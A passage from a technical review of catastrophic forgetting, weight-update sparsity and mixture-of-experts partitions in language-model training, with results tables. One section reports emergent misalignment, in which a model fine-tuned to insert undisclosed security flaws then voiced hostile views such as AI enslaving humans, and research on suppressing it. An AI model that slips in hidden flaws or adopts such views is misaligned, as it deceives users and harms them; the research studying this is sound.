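| Nothing further | 6.5 | 13.3 | 3.5 | 46.0 |
| Math | 25.8 | 22.0 | 2.3 | 43.3 |
| Search | 23.3 | 45.2 | 2.0 | 39.8 |
| Shop | 6.0 | 14.6 | 34.0 | 41.3 |
| Instructions | 10.2 | 33.5 | 29.6 | 84.8 |

Training on the shop removed everything the model had gained in math and nearly everything it had gained in search. This is catastrophic forgetting in a modern language model, much like what McCloskey and Cohen found.

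The last row is more surprising because training on instructions raised the search score from 14.6 to 33.5 without including any search tasks. Most of the ability to search must still have been in the weights, but the shop training had stopped the model from using it.

A token-by-token comparison also suggests that the damage was selective. The researchers took answers from the model trained on math and checked whether later versions still chose the same next token. They nearly always did where the math model had been confident, and most of the changes came at the few points where it had been uncertain.

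Supervised fine-tuning may explain some of the difference from Nvidia's results, since it changed the weights three to seven times as much as reinforcement learning. It can't be the whole explanation, because the search stage also included fine-tuning and math scores fell by only 2.5 points. The shop was probably also less similar to the earlier tasks. Unlike Nvidia's model, this one was not fine-tuned on all the domains together before the sequence began.

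Wang, Wang and colleagues then tried several ways to recover the lost skills. For comparison, they trained four separate specialists from the base model.

| Method | Math | Search | Shop | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence only | 10.2 | 33.5 | 29.6 | 84.8 |
| Distillation from the model saved after each stage | 21.3 | 45.2 | 27.7 | 84.6 |
| Fine-tuning on the specialists' answers | 22.3 | 48.3 | 22.3 | 53.6 |
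| Averaging the weights from the four stages | 14.8 | 39.0 | 11.8 | 74.6 |
| Separate adapters | 21.0 | 49.7 | 32.9 | 85.0 |
| Four separate specialists | 25.8 | 49.9 | 33.2 | 86.2 |

Distillation gave the best balance among the methods that keep everything in shared weights, but its results depended on the choice of teachers. When the researchers distilled only the search model into the model that had just finished the shop stage, search performance recovered completely but the shop score fell from 34.0 to 15.8.

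Mixing data from different domains doesn't always prevent interference. Fine-tuning on the specialists' answers lowered the instruction score by 31 points, even though the data included answers from the instruction specialist. Giving each domain an equal share of the data didn't help.

The separate adapters came closest to the specialists. This method starts with the model fine-tuned on the specialists' answers and uses LoRA to train a correction for each domain. The system picks an adapter based on the instructions and tools it is given. The researchers haven't tested it on tasks that need two specialties at once. All of these results come from a single model and mainly from one order of training stages.

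### Do developers absorb the interference?

On one reading of this evidence, interference in frontier training affects developers' choices more than the final model's weights. When a training stage damages a skill that the data no longer exercises, gradient descent can't respond, but developers can see the score fall and change the plan. They act as a kind of outer loop, like the one that trained networks to forget less, except that they adjust schedules and data instead of weights.

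Much of what the laboratories report fits this reading. DeepSeek merged its reinforcement-learning stages to avoid forgetting. Nvidia removed prompts that caused conflicts, chose the order of its stages by experiment, and later added teacher models to correct the remaining problems. Some developers have used separate models. Wang, Lee and colleagues report that Alibaba first released Qwen3 as one model that could either reason at length or answer immediately, then returned to separate models, which were better at reasoning. OpenAI launched GPT-5 with a router that chose between two models.

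Developers can train separate copies of a model on tasks that conflict, then have one student model learn from all of the copies in the same stage. If this is the main response to interference, the final model has little need to become modular.

There are good reasons to doubt that interference is why developers train specialists, though. DeepSeek gives forgetting as a reason for mixing its reinforcement learning, but presents its specialists as a source of training data. Separate runs also have practical advantages. A program can check a math answer almost instantly, while checking one batch of code took Nvidia about 20 minutes, or 7 once it ran the checks in parallel. With separate runs, math doesn't have to wait for code, and each domain can have its own settings. *To Mix or To Merge* adds to the doubt, since it found that domains barely interfered and that mixed training took less compute.

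Training skills in separate runs doesn't remove the conflict between them, because the final model still has to hold every skill in one set of weights. In *ACLArena*, every method that relied on shared weights lost some performance in at least one domain. Distillation replaces interference between successive tasks with interference between tasks learned together, which can also lead a network to separate tasks internally. Whether this happens in language models depends on which weights each stage changes, and benchmark scores can't show that.

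Keeping everything in one model can also cause very little loss in performance. After its eleven consecutive training rounds, Nvidia's model that can either reason or answer instantly solved 37.2% of the software-repair problems, compared with 38.5% for a version of the same size trained only to reason.

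## Do later training stages write to separate parts of a language model?

Later training stages don't appear to write to separate parts of a language model. Reinforcement learning often leaves most weights unchanged, but the weights it does change are spread through almost the whole network, and runs on different data tend to change the same weights.

If each stage did have its own part, a later stage would change few weights, and those weights would matter little to earlier abilities. If the stage damaged an earlier ability anyway, reversing the changes in the damaged part should repair it. (Reversing every change always works, because it simply puts the old weights back, so only a selective reversal is informative.)

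### A few weights in every matrix

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared the weights of ten models before and after reinforcement learning. Across seven training algorithms, reinforcement learning changed about 5% to 30% of the weights, while supervised fine-tuning changed 85% to 94%.

In two cases they went back to the starting model, froze every weight that the first training run had left unchanged, and trained only the others. The resulting model was almost identical to the one from the first run and did at least as well on every test.

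The small number of changed weights fits the first prediction, but sparse changes alone don't make a module. Nearly every weight matrix, in every layer, had a similar share of changed weights. If a unit has 4,096 incoming connections and training changes a random 20% of them, about 819 change at that unit and about as many at every other unit in the layer, so no group of units is specific to the new stage. The count also doesn't show what the changed weights did before, and they could be the ones that an earlier ability needs most.

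The updates don't show a clean separation between subspaces either. The rank of an update is the number of independent directions in which it can change a layer's output, and here it averaged more than 99% of the maximum. To leave an earlier task's activity alone, an update must give zero for every direction that activity uses. In a square matrix 4,096 units wide, an update with 99.5% of full rank gives zero in only about 20 directions. (Rank counts tiny changes as much as large ones, so the update could still be close to zero in many more.)

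Different training runs also tend to change the same weights. Mukherjee and colleagues trained one copy of a model on a dataset of preferences between answers and another copy on answers to math problems. Of the weights that changed in the math run, 67.1% also changed in the preference run, compared with the 36.7% expected by chance. If the two kinds of training changed separate parts of the model, the overlap should have been below chance.

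### Rounding and small steps

Much of the sparsity comes from rounding. Language models usually compute with bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with only two or three significant digits. Training normally keeps a more precise copy of each weight, but the model uses the rounded one.

Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, calculated how rounding affects small weight updates. A change has to be about 1/256 of a weight's size to alter the rounded value, or about 0.00008 for a weight of 0.02. At a typical learning rate for reinforcement learning, one step moves a weight by about 0.000003, so it would take about 26 steps in the same direction to change the rounded value. In their runs, about 99% of the weights had a nonzero gradient at each step, but about 99% of the rounded weights stayed the same from one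 step to the next.

Two experiments confirm that training can change the weights it had left unchanged. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, repeated their training with 32-bit numbers and got models that performed identically, but the weight updates were no longer sparse. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, raised the learning rate, and most of the sparsity disappeared.

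Zhu and colleagues also criticized the earlier measurements by Mukherjee and colleagues, which treated any difference below 0.00001 as no change even though the gaps between bfloat16 numbers depend on the size of the number. With a measure that allows for this, reinforcement learning still left far more weights unchanged (between 36% and 92%) than supervised fine-tuning did (at most 19%).

Mukherjee and colleagues attributed the difference mainly to the training data. In reinforcement learning a model usually trains on its own answers, which already have a high probability, so the weights need little adjustment. When they fine-tuned a model on its own correct answers, 91.2% of the weights stayed the same.

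In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) separated the effect of training on a model's own answers from the effect of the learning rate. They trained small models to learn from larger ones and varied which of the two wrote the training answers. Training on the small model's own answers never produced a sparser update than training on the large model's answers under the same settings. The learning rate mattered much more. At a rate of 0.00001, 85% to 90% of the weights stayed the same, compared with only 52% to 60% at 0.00005. A low learning rate therefore seems to be the main cause of sparsity, at least in short training runs of this kind.

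The visible changes also keep appearing in the same places, which rounding doesn't explain. Zhu and colleagues compared five reinforcement learning runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms. The changes overlapped more than expected by chance, and in some matrices they formed stripes along whole rows or columns. When the researchers rotated parts of the starting model without changing its function, the extra overlap disappeared. The locations therefore seem to depend on how pretraining arranged the weights rather than on what the model learns in the new stage.

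Runs that update the same locations can still change them in different ways. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) found that models trained by reinforcement learning don't converge on shared update directions, while models from supervised fine-tuning do. It also found that sparsity falls as reinforcement learning continues.

### Staying close to the old model

Reinforcement learning may cause less forgetting because it keeps a model's behavior close to what it was, wherever the changes are stored. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on math, science questions and tool use, using reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning with dozens of settings for each. At the same score on the new task, the models trained with reinforcement learning kept more of their old abilities.

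To find out why, they used a small network that had learned to classify clothing and to tell odd digits from even ones. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, so there were many equally good ways to do the digit task. They then trained the network further on digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. The best predictor was the KL divergence on the new task,

Σ p log(p/q)

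where p is the original model's probability for an answer, q is the new model's, and the sum covers all possible answers. It explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, and 71% in the language models. In the small network, measures of how far the weights had moved explained only 34% to 58%.

Suppose a model gives probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1 to two correct answers and 0.5 to a wrong one. Reinforcement learning rewards correct answers as the model produces them, so it tends to scale both up in proportion, to 0.8 and 0.2. If someone else's demonstrations all use the second answer, supervised fine-tuning pushes that answer toward 1, which is a much larger change in behavior. Supervised fine-tuning caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning when its labels were chosen to be correct but as close as possible to the original network's answers.

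Training is called on-policy when it uses the model's own current answers. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also credits on-policy data with reducing forgetting, and found that a model forgets much less during supervised fine-tuning if it writes new practice answers at every epoch. Answers written once by the starting model were not enough. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation, in which reinforcement learning strengthens every strategy that works, while supervised fine-tuning strengthens only the ones in the demonstrations. The paper also reports an exception, in which a model trained with supervised fine-tuning beat the reinforcement learning models on a difficult science test outside its training.

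Newer experiments suggest that much of the advantage of on-policy training comes from the choice of settings. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, compared ordinary supervised fine-tuning with self-distillation, an on-policy method in which a copy of the model that has seen the correct answer guides the model's own attempts. They chose the settings for each method by adding up the gain on the new task and the change in old abilities, instead of looking only at the gain. These are the results for a 7-billion-parameter model, in percentage points:

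| New task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: old abilities lost | Self-distillation: gain | Self-distillation: old abilities lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 34.6 | 1.4 | 37.0 | 3.2 |
| Tool use | 28.5 | 2.7 | 28.5 | 2.1 |
| Bar exam questions | 23.3 | 9.9 | 26.7 | 5.4 |

The methods were about equally good on science and tool use, but self-distillation was clearly better on law. It also worked across a wider range of learning rates.

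Piskorz and colleagues found the same pattern in their controlled comparison. Scores on unrelated tests changed by at most 1.3 points at the lower learning rate, but fell by 11 to 14 points at the higher rate, whichever model had written the answers. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) also found that fine-tuning with a low learning rate reduces forgetting, and that replay makes a high learning rate much safer.

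Shenfeld and colleagues had tried many settings too, so poor tuning may not explain the whole disagreement. The results are compatible if a low learning rate also keeps a model's behavior close to the original. It would then reduce forgetting and leave more weights unchanged, without the sparsity causing the reduced forgetting.

### Rows for tokens that never appear

Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, identified which weights contribute to forgetting by freezing one group at a time during training. If freezing a group reduces forgetting, changes to that group must have contributed to the forgetting. They mainly trained models on Korean text and measured how much worse the models became at predicting English and code.

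Much of the damage was in the output embeddings, a table with one row for each token in the vocabulary. The model scores each possible next token by multiplying its row by the activity in the last layer. In five of six models, freezing the part of this table with the smallest gradients reduced forgetting by 31% to 51% without slowing the learning of Korean. Freezing weights with equally small gradients elsewhere in the model made almost no difference.

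The affected rows belong to tokens that rarely or never occur in the new text. The gradient for a token's row is

(p − 1)**h** if the token is the correct next one, and p**h** if it isn't

where p is the model's probability for the token and **h** is the activity in the last layer. A token that never occurs in Korean text is never correct, so every step pushes its score down slightly.

These pushes would hardly matter if the optimizer didn't enlarge them. Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, divides each gradient by its recent typical size. For a steady gradient of size g, the step is about

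η g/(g + ε)

where η is the learning rate and ε is a small constant, normally 10⁻⁸. If g is 10⁻⁷, the step is 0.91η, almost as large as for a gradient a thousand times bigger. Han and colleagues raised ε to 10⁻⁴ for the output embeddings only, which cuts this step to about 0.001η.

That change removed 39.4% to 67.9% of the forgetting in seven models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. The range excludes an eighth, smaller model because it collapsed at its usual learning rate. The models generally learned Korean as well as they did without the change, although one model's results varied widely between runs.

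Here the harmful and useful changes were largely in different weights, which is the closest this evidence comes to showing separation. But the rows for absent tokens don't store the new language. When Han and colleagues froze weights with larger gradients elsewhere in the network, the models learned less Korean, so the new knowledge is stored there, among the weights that support older abilities.

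Selective reversal also failed. After training, Han and colleagues removed the drift shared by the rows for absent tokens, but reversed less than 5% of the forgetting. They attribute this to other changes in the same table, which had compensated for the drift by then. When they removed those changes and left the drift, forgetting became 1.6 to 2.4 times worse.

Which parts of the model cause the forgetting also depends on the data. When two of the models were trained on English instructions, whose vocabulary they already knew well, freezing the output embeddings removed less than 3% of the forgetting. Freezing the feed-forward layers removed 28% and 40%, but it also slowed learning. Most post-training of frontier models is probably closer to this case, because it seldom introduces a new language.

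### Features that fade or go unread

In *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026) describe forgetting in terms of features, the patterns that a network's layers detect, such as a color or a curve. They assume that each feature has its own direction in a layer's activity. Forgetting can then happen because the layer represents a feature less distinctly, or because later layers no longer read it correctly.

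Their toy model has one layer and a reader. Each feature i has a strength f in the current input and a vector **φ** that gives its direction and size in the layer. The output is

**w** · (f₁**φ**₁ + f₂**φ**₂ + …)

where **w** is the reader's vector. A feature's capacity measures how far it has a direction to itself:

C = (**φ**ᵢ · **φ**ᵢ)² / Σ (**φ**ᵢ · **φ**ⱼ)²

with the sum running over all features j, including i itself. Two features of length 1 at right angles each have a capacity of 1. If they rotate until they are 60° apart, each drops to 0.8. If one of them then fades to half its length, its capacity drops to 0.5. No later layer can fully undo this loss, because the features have become hard to tell apart.

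A feature can be misread even when it keeps its full capacity. If a reader points along a feature of length 1, it reads the feature at full strength. If training then rotates the feature by 60° and the reader doesn't move, it reads the feature at only half strength. Realigning the reader would restore the ability.

Training on a second task moves a feature only if the feature is active in that task. Two tasks that share no features therefore don't interfere, unless weight decay (a steady shrinking of all weights) makes the unused features fade. Interference is worst when both tasks activate a feature but use it in conflicting ways. This fits Lee, Goldt and Saxe's finding that somewhat similar tasks can interfere the most. In simulations, adding readers or layers made forgetting worse.

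Features in a real network are not known in advance, so Masip and colleagues used a crosscoder to estimate them. A crosscoder is a second network that learns one list of features shared by several versions of a model, and a separate vector for each feature in each version. Comparing a feature's vectors across versions shows how it changed during training. Masip and colleagues applied the crosscoder to an image network that learned ten kinds of photograph in five tasks, two kinds at a time.

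The important features of early tasks faded during later ones, but they didn't overlap much more than before. The researchers built a new reader for each task from the current position of its features. If misreading were the main problem, this should have restored accuracy, but it did so only for the first task and barely helped the others. They concluded that fading was the main cause of the lost accuracy. The features also stayed active in every task, so the tasks did not have separate sets of features.

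This is a small case study on images, and the list of features is only an estimate. The features overlapped more when the network had to choose among all the classes instead of just the two in a task. These results don't establish that fading is also the main cause in language models.

### Old mechanisms, reused or masked

Fine-tuning often adjusts mechanisms that a model already has. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Shaham and colleagues, 2024) studied how a 7-billion-parameter model tracks which object is in which box. Fine-tuned versions of the model, including one trained on arithmetic, did this better than the original but used largely the same components.

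*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) identifies the attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that a 3-billion-parameter model needed to answer chemistry questions before and after it trained on science questions. The original model used 297 of its 576 heads. The model still used 52% of those heads after supervised fine-tuning, and 68% of them after further reinforcement learning.

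Circuits of these sizes would share 46% and 51% of the original heads by chance. The overlap for reinforcement learning is well above chance, which suggests that the model reused the original heads. The overlap for supervised fine-tuning is only slightly above chance, so either fine-tuning reorganized how the model answers or the search doesn't find the same heads reliably. These heads are the ones for the new task, so the result provides little evidence about whether older abilities survived.

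Some abilities that seem lost after fine-tuning are still in the weights. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), Jain, Kirk and colleagues trained small models whose abilities they knew exactly. Fine-tuning rarely removed an ability. It usually added a small change on top, which they call a wrapper, that stopped the model from using the ability. When they fine-tuned again on a task that needed the ability, it came back within a few gradient steps.

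Larger models show signs of the same thing. When Wang, Wang and colleagues trained a model on four skills in a row, it nearly lost its ability to search, then regained much of it while training on something else. Joshi and colleagues found that fine-tuning mostly lowered scores on tests where the model has to write an answer, such as code or math. Scores on multiple-choice tests changed much less, which could mean that the model kept the knowledge but became worse at producing it in the right form.

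A wrapper works by controlling a mechanism that the old and new stages share, so it isn't a separate part for the new stage, even though it is a small, removable change. Fast relearning doesn't show that the two stages are stored separately either, since French measured relearning time in 1991 in networks where every memory used the same eight hidden units.

### Narrow training with broad effects

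Training on a narrow task can have broad side effects, which would be unexpected if each stage wrote only to its own part of the model. Joshi and colleagues tracked nine existing abilities, including coding, following instructions and refusing harmful requests, as a model trained on science questions. Most of these abilities rose and fell together across training settings. Choosing the settings using only three of the abilities gave the same result as using all nine.

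The best-known example is emergent misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant adds security flaws without telling the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code, such as that AI should enslave humans. It did so about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, whereas the original model never did. The effect didn't appear when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. This suggests that the model learned something about the assistant's intentions as well as about code.

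A leading explanation is that the training strengthens a feature the model already has. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a team at OpenAI compared a model's internal features before and after such training. One feature, which responds to morally dubious characters in ordinary text, became much more active. Strengthening it made a normal model misbehave, and suppressing it made a misaligned model behave better. Fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples also restored good behavior.

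On this account, the change is fairly localized, since a single direction in the model's activity controls much of it. But that direction comes from pretraining and affects many kinds of conversation. A small change can have broad effects because the model uses the same features in many contexts.

### Modularity from stage to stage

No published study appears to have measured modularity in the same language model after pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in turn. The closest work covers either finished models or the very beginning of pretraining.

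Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable But Not Detachable*, found strong functional modularity in three finished models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. For each of four kinds of text (English, Spanish, Chinese and code), they silenced the 2% of neurons most specific to it. This badly damaged the model's predictions for that kind of text, but harmed its predictions for the other three hardly more than silencing random neurons did. The four groups of neurons hardly overlapped.

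Academic subjects gave a very different result. None of the 939,008 neurons in the three models had more than 60% of its activity in one of four subject areas. Silencing the neurons most specific to one area also hurt performance in the others, although it hurt that area up to 2.4 times as much. A simple classifier could still identify the subject area from the models' activity more than 85% of the time, so the activity contained information about the subject even though no separate set of neurons handled it.

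Armstrong and colleagues conclude that separate groups form only where the training text differs at the level of tokens. If so, later stages should produce few of them, because most of their data is in languages and formats the model already knows. The groups that did form also contributed to more than one skill. Silencing the code neurons lowered scores on math problems written in English by 16 to 24 points more than silencing random neurons did.

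*Pre-carved Niches* (Li and Li, 2026) followed a 410-million-parameter model step by step through early pretraining. For each of 14 tasks, it listed the 1% of neurons that contributed most to the model's answers. Two similar grammar tasks shared 15% of these neurons before training, when the weights were still random. The overlap then grew in two sudden jumps and was above 50% after about 80 steps.

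The overlap at the start can't be a response to interference, because the model had not yet learned anything. It must come from the architecture and the similarity of the test sentences. Any study that tracks modularity across training stages needs the same kind of baseline. Without one, researchers may mistake a division that was present from the first step for an effect of training.

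## Do built-in partitions reduce forgetting in language models?

Built-in partitions reduce forgetting in language models, but usually by a modest amount, and replaying old data reduces it more. The most important partition in practice is the mixture of experts, because many frontier models already have one. Developers adopted it to save computation, so any protection it gives to old knowledge is a side effect.

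In an ordinary transformer layer, a feed-forward network processes each token separately after the attention step. A mixture-of-experts layer has many feed-forward networks, the experts, instead of one. A router gives every expert a score for the current token and selects the K experts with the highest scores. If x is the token's activity, the layer outputs

x + Σ α f(x)

summed over the selected experts, where f(x) is an expert's output and α is its share, calculated from the scores.

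Suppose four experts score 2, 1, 0 and −1, and K is 2. The first two get shares of about 0.73 and 0.27. The other two contribute nothing to the output, so their gradient from the task loss is zero. If every math token went to the first two experts, training on math would leave what the other two had learned intact.

Real models fall short of this ideal. Load balancing spreads each domain over many experts, the router changes during training, and all tokens use the same attention weights.

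### Balanced experts

The zero gradient applies to a single token, but a training step covers a whole batch. Thérien, Joseph and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Pre-training of MoEs*, studied models with about 2 billion parameters, of which about 500 million are active for each token. In one design, the router chose 3 of 31 experts for each token, and each training step covered about 2.1 million tokens. If the router spread the load evenly, each expert would process 3/31 of those tokens, or about 200,000, and would therefore get a gradient at every step.

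Developers deliberately keep the load even across experts. The Vector Institute's *Mixture-of-Experts* explains that a router without constraints tends to send more inputs to the few experts that do well early in training, and the others then get too little training to catch up. Uneven loads also slow a model down when its experts are on different chips.

Experts can still specialize when the load is spread evenly across them, provided the training data are mixed. For example, eight equally common domains could each have their own expert. But if a later stage trains on math alone, keeping the load even requires sending math tokens to all eight experts.

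Thérien and colleagues trained their models on 400 billion tokens of English web text, then on 200 billion tokens of mostly German text or mostly code. Replayed English text made up 40% of the data in the German stage and 30% in the code stage. For comparison, they retrained one mixture of experts and one dense model (a model without experts) from scratch on all the data.

| Accuracy on English benchmarks (%) | Continued training | Retrained from scratch |
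|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts, after German | 53.6 | 53.9 |
| Dense model, after German | 48.2 | 48.4 |
| Mixture of experts, after code | 53.7 | 54.8 |
| Dense model, after code | 49.2 | 49.6 |

Continued training used a third as much compute as retraining and performed nearly as well. But the gap between the two was no smaller for the mixture of experts than for the dense model. With this much replay, the partition did not visibly help the model keep old knowledge.

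Routing of English text also stayed fairly balanced. Thérien and colleagues measured the busiest expert's share of the load in each layer. Compared with the retrained model, this figure was 16% lower after training on German and 7% higher after training on code. This doesn't show that tokens kept their experts, because the figure would stay the same if two experts swapped all their tokens.

In *SAME*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured how evenly a model spreads each task across its experts. They added small LoRA experts to a 7-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images, then trained it on eight tasks in turn. In the layer they examined, routing scored between 0.905 and 0.956 on every task, where 1 means that it uses all experts equally. Updates for each task therefore reached nearly all the experts, although this doesn't establish that load balancing caused the even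 spread.

### A changing router

An expert can retain old knowledge that is useless if the router stops sending the right tokens to that expert. To isolate this effect, Xie and colleagues took the model saved after the first task, a set of science questions, and replaced only its router with routers from later in training. Overlap with the original routing was 0.933 after the second task and 0.927 after the eighth, with a low of 0.912 and no steady decline. Accuracy fell by 0.8% to 2.1%.

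In ordinary training, the model lost 11.9 points on the same science questions by the end of the sequence. Changes to the router's own weights therefore explain only a small part of the forgetting.

The test kept the router's inputs fixed, but routing can also change when those inputs change. *GRIP* (2026) describes this problem in a 30-billion-parameter mixture of experts trained to unlearn hazardous knowledge about cyberattacks. Freezing the router's weights doesn't freeze its decisions, because changes to experts in earlier layers alter the activity that reaches it.

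Xie and colleagues also ran the opposite test, freezing the experts from each later stage and retraining only the router on the science questions. Accuracy still didn't recover and was generally lower for later stages, so the experts themselves had changed.

Much of this damage was a trivial capitalization error. After the second task, 70.6% of the model's answers to the science questions were correct except for a lowercase letter where the test required a capital. The second and fifth tasks, which mostly have lowercase answers, caused the sharpest drops. The third task has more capitalized answers, and scores on the science questions rose again after it. Retraining the router didn't prevent the drops after the second and fifth tasks, which suggests that most of the experts had learned to answer in lowercase.

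One result seems to contradict the finding that router changes have little effect. When Xie and colleagues limited router updates to directions that barely affect inputs from old tasks, average final accuracy across the eight tasks rose from 50.6% to 61.3%. Protecting the experts as well raised it to 65.9%. Limiting router updates likely helps because the router also determines which experts each new task modifies, so stable routing could protect old experts from being overwritten. Swapping routers after training can't measure this benefit.

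There are simpler ways to stabilize a router. *Router Prior Bias* (2026) records how strongly the original router favors each expert, adds a bias toward those preferences during post-training, and removes it afterward. *Theory on Mixture-of-Experts in Continual Learning* (2024) goes further, finding that in its linear model the system settles only if the router stops learning after enough rounds of training.

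Routing may also look easier in experiments than it is in practice. *Is Our Benchmark Enough?* found that the tasks in one image-and-text benchmark are so distinct that a simple untrained rule matched a large learned router. Inputs that could belong to either of two tasks, as in the blob experiment, are much harder to route.

### Shared attention

Even a stable router can't send different kinds of information to different experts if they arrive already mixed. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Multi-Head Attention as a Source of Catastrophic Forgetting in MoE Transformers* that attention causes this mixing. Each attention head gathers different information, but the layer combines the heads' outputs into one vector before routing, so the router has to send the whole combination to the same experts.

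Chen and colleagues described each token by its domain, the opinion expressed in the text, how common the token is and where it appears. They then estimated how many combinations of these features share a route as

N = 1 / Σ p²

where p is the share of the route's tokens that have a given combination. Four equally common combinations give an N of 4. If one accounts for 70% of the tokens and three others for 10% each, N is about 1.9. Routes with a higher N tended to lose more performance on old tasks.

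Their remedy splits the combined vector into slices and gives each slice its own router and experts. They tested it on eight language tasks in sequence. The table gives the average change on earlier tasks, in percentage points:

| Method | 0.6-billion-parameter model | 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| One shared LoRA adapter | −19.0 | −7.3 |
| Ordinary LoRA experts | −11.2 | −5.5 |
| Separate routing for each slice | −4.5 | −5.1 |

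In the small model, experts clearly helped, and routing slices separately helped further. The second gain isn't explained by a larger number of possible routes, because ordinary experts with about as many routes (65,780, compared with 65,536 for separate routing) and a similar parameter budget still lost 9.3 points. In the larger model, separate routing reduced the loss by only 0.4 points. A method with no experts, which keeps each task's updates in orthogonal directions, did about as well, losing 5.4 points.

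The proposed mechanism is also incomplete. Chen and colleagues found that gradients for different combinations were nearly at right angles and treat this as a source of conflict, but gradients at right angles don't conflict to first order. The damage would have to come from curvature or from the minority of combinations whose gradients oppose each other.

Attention can also cause forgetting more directly, because every token depends on the same attention weights and training can overwrite them. Freezing those weights would prevent this, but it can keep the model from learning.

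### Separate experts for separate domains

Designers can avoid some of these problems by deciding in advance which expert learns what. *DEMix Layers* (Gururangan et al., 2022) gave a language model a separate expert for each domain of text, so that designers could add or remove a domain without retraining the others. *Lifelong Language Pretraining with Distribution-Specialized Experts* (Wuyang Chen et al., 2023) added experts as the pretraining data changed and froze the old ones. A newer method, *LEGO*, also adds experts and pushes tokens from the new domain toward them, but it keeps the old experts' weights close to their earlier values instead of freezing them.

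Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026), in *Train Separately, Merge Together*, applied the idea to post-training. They started with a 7-billion-parameter chat model and added math, code, tool use and safety:

1. For each domain, they built a model with two experts. One was a frozen copy of the chat model's feed-forward networks, and the other learned the new domain.
2. They trained each model separately. Math and code went through mid-training, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, while tool use and safety had only fine-tuning.
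3. They put the four new experts and the frozen one into a single model and averaged the attention weights and other shared parts.
4. They trained only the router, on 5% of the fine-tuning data.

Keeping all the shared parts frozen throughout didn't work. Reinforcement learning on math made no progress until the attention and other shared weights could change. The tool-use expert scored 20.3 with the token embeddings and output layer frozen, and 46.4 with them trainable.

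They compared the merged model with one dense model trained further on the new domains in sequence, and with dense models retrained on all the domains together:

| Model | Overall | Chat | Math | Code | Tool use | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.3 | 48.9 | 23.6 | 11.8 | 25.3 | 51.3 |
| Sequential, no mid-training | 45.3 | 38.8 | 45.0 | 42.9 | 40.9 | 93.1 |
| Retrained, no mid-training | 47.8 | 43.9 | 48.7 | 43.6 | 45.3 | 92.8 |
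| Separate experts, merged | 49.1 | 38.7 | 56.2 | 49.9 | 45.6 | 94.0 |
| Retrained, with mid-training | 50.5 | 43.2 | 55.9 | 59.6 | 45.9 | 90.4 |

The overall score also includes knowledge and reasoning. The separate experts beat sequential training by 3.8 points, but the sequential model had no mid-training. Mid-training added 2.7 points in the retrained models. If it would have helped the sequential model about as much, separating the experts accounts for about one point of the difference.

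Morrison and colleagues argue that their method prevents later reinforcement learning from damaging safety. The table supports this only weakly, because the sequential model scored 93.1 on safety, less than a point below the merged model.

Freezing the expert also failed to preserve chat performance. The merged model's chat score fell from 48.9 to 38.7, almost exactly as far as the sequential model's, while the retrained models kept more of the original score. Changes to attention can't be the whole reason, because the safety expert's own training never changed the attention weights, yet its two-expert model scored only 38.1 on chat. The old feed-forward weights were still there, but the new expert also contributed to the output, and the embeddings and output layer had changed.

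Replay accounted for much of the retention of old abilities. Morrison and colleagues tested a two-expert model in which one expert was frozen. When they fine-tuned the other expert on math alone, the model's chat score dropped to 15.7. Adding general fine-tuning data raised it to 40.9.

The partition is more useful for updating a model. Replacing the code expert with one trained on newer data and with reinforcement learning raised the code score by 16.5 points and changed every other category by less than 2 points. Adding a domain means training one new expert and retraining the router. A developer who adds four equally large domains one at a time and retrains on everything each time processes 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 domains' worth of data, compared with 4 for separate experts.

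The savings in training come with more computation when the model is used. The merged model performs best with all five experts active for every token, and nearly as well with four. With only one active, its math score is 12.2, lower than the starting model's. If the router had cleanly separated the domains, the math expert could have solved math problems with little input from the other experts.

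### Columns with their own attention

*Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning* (Chu, Pai and Ma, 2026) introduces NESTOR, an architecture that also partitions attention. NESTOR groups layers into blocks and divides each block into eight columns, each with its own attention weights and experts. A router first sends each token to some columns, where it can attend only to other tokens in the same column. A second router then selects experts within the column. Both routers choose based on the token's activity, so they don't need task labels.

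In a simplified linear version, Chu and colleagues calculated what happens when a trained model learns a new domain that uses only one column. The other columns don't change, so performance on old domains that use them doesn't fall. In an ordinary mixture of experts, learning the new domain also changes the value map, the part of attention that determines what information each token passes on. The resulting loss on an old domain at first grows with the square of training time, and it is larger when the two domains read from similar directions in the activity.

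The calculation assumes that the model uses only the column each token belongs to. The real model is much less divided. It uses three of the eight columns for each token in the first block, and the number rises to all eight in the last.

Chu and colleagues tested forgetting in a NESTOR model and an ordinary mixture of experts, each with about 500 million active parameters, and in a dense model with 1 billion parameters. The three models had similar losses after pretraining. The researchers then trained separate copies of each model on books, math, code and German, using 0.5 billion tokens per copy and freezing the routers of the two partitioned models. All three models learned the new domains about equally well.

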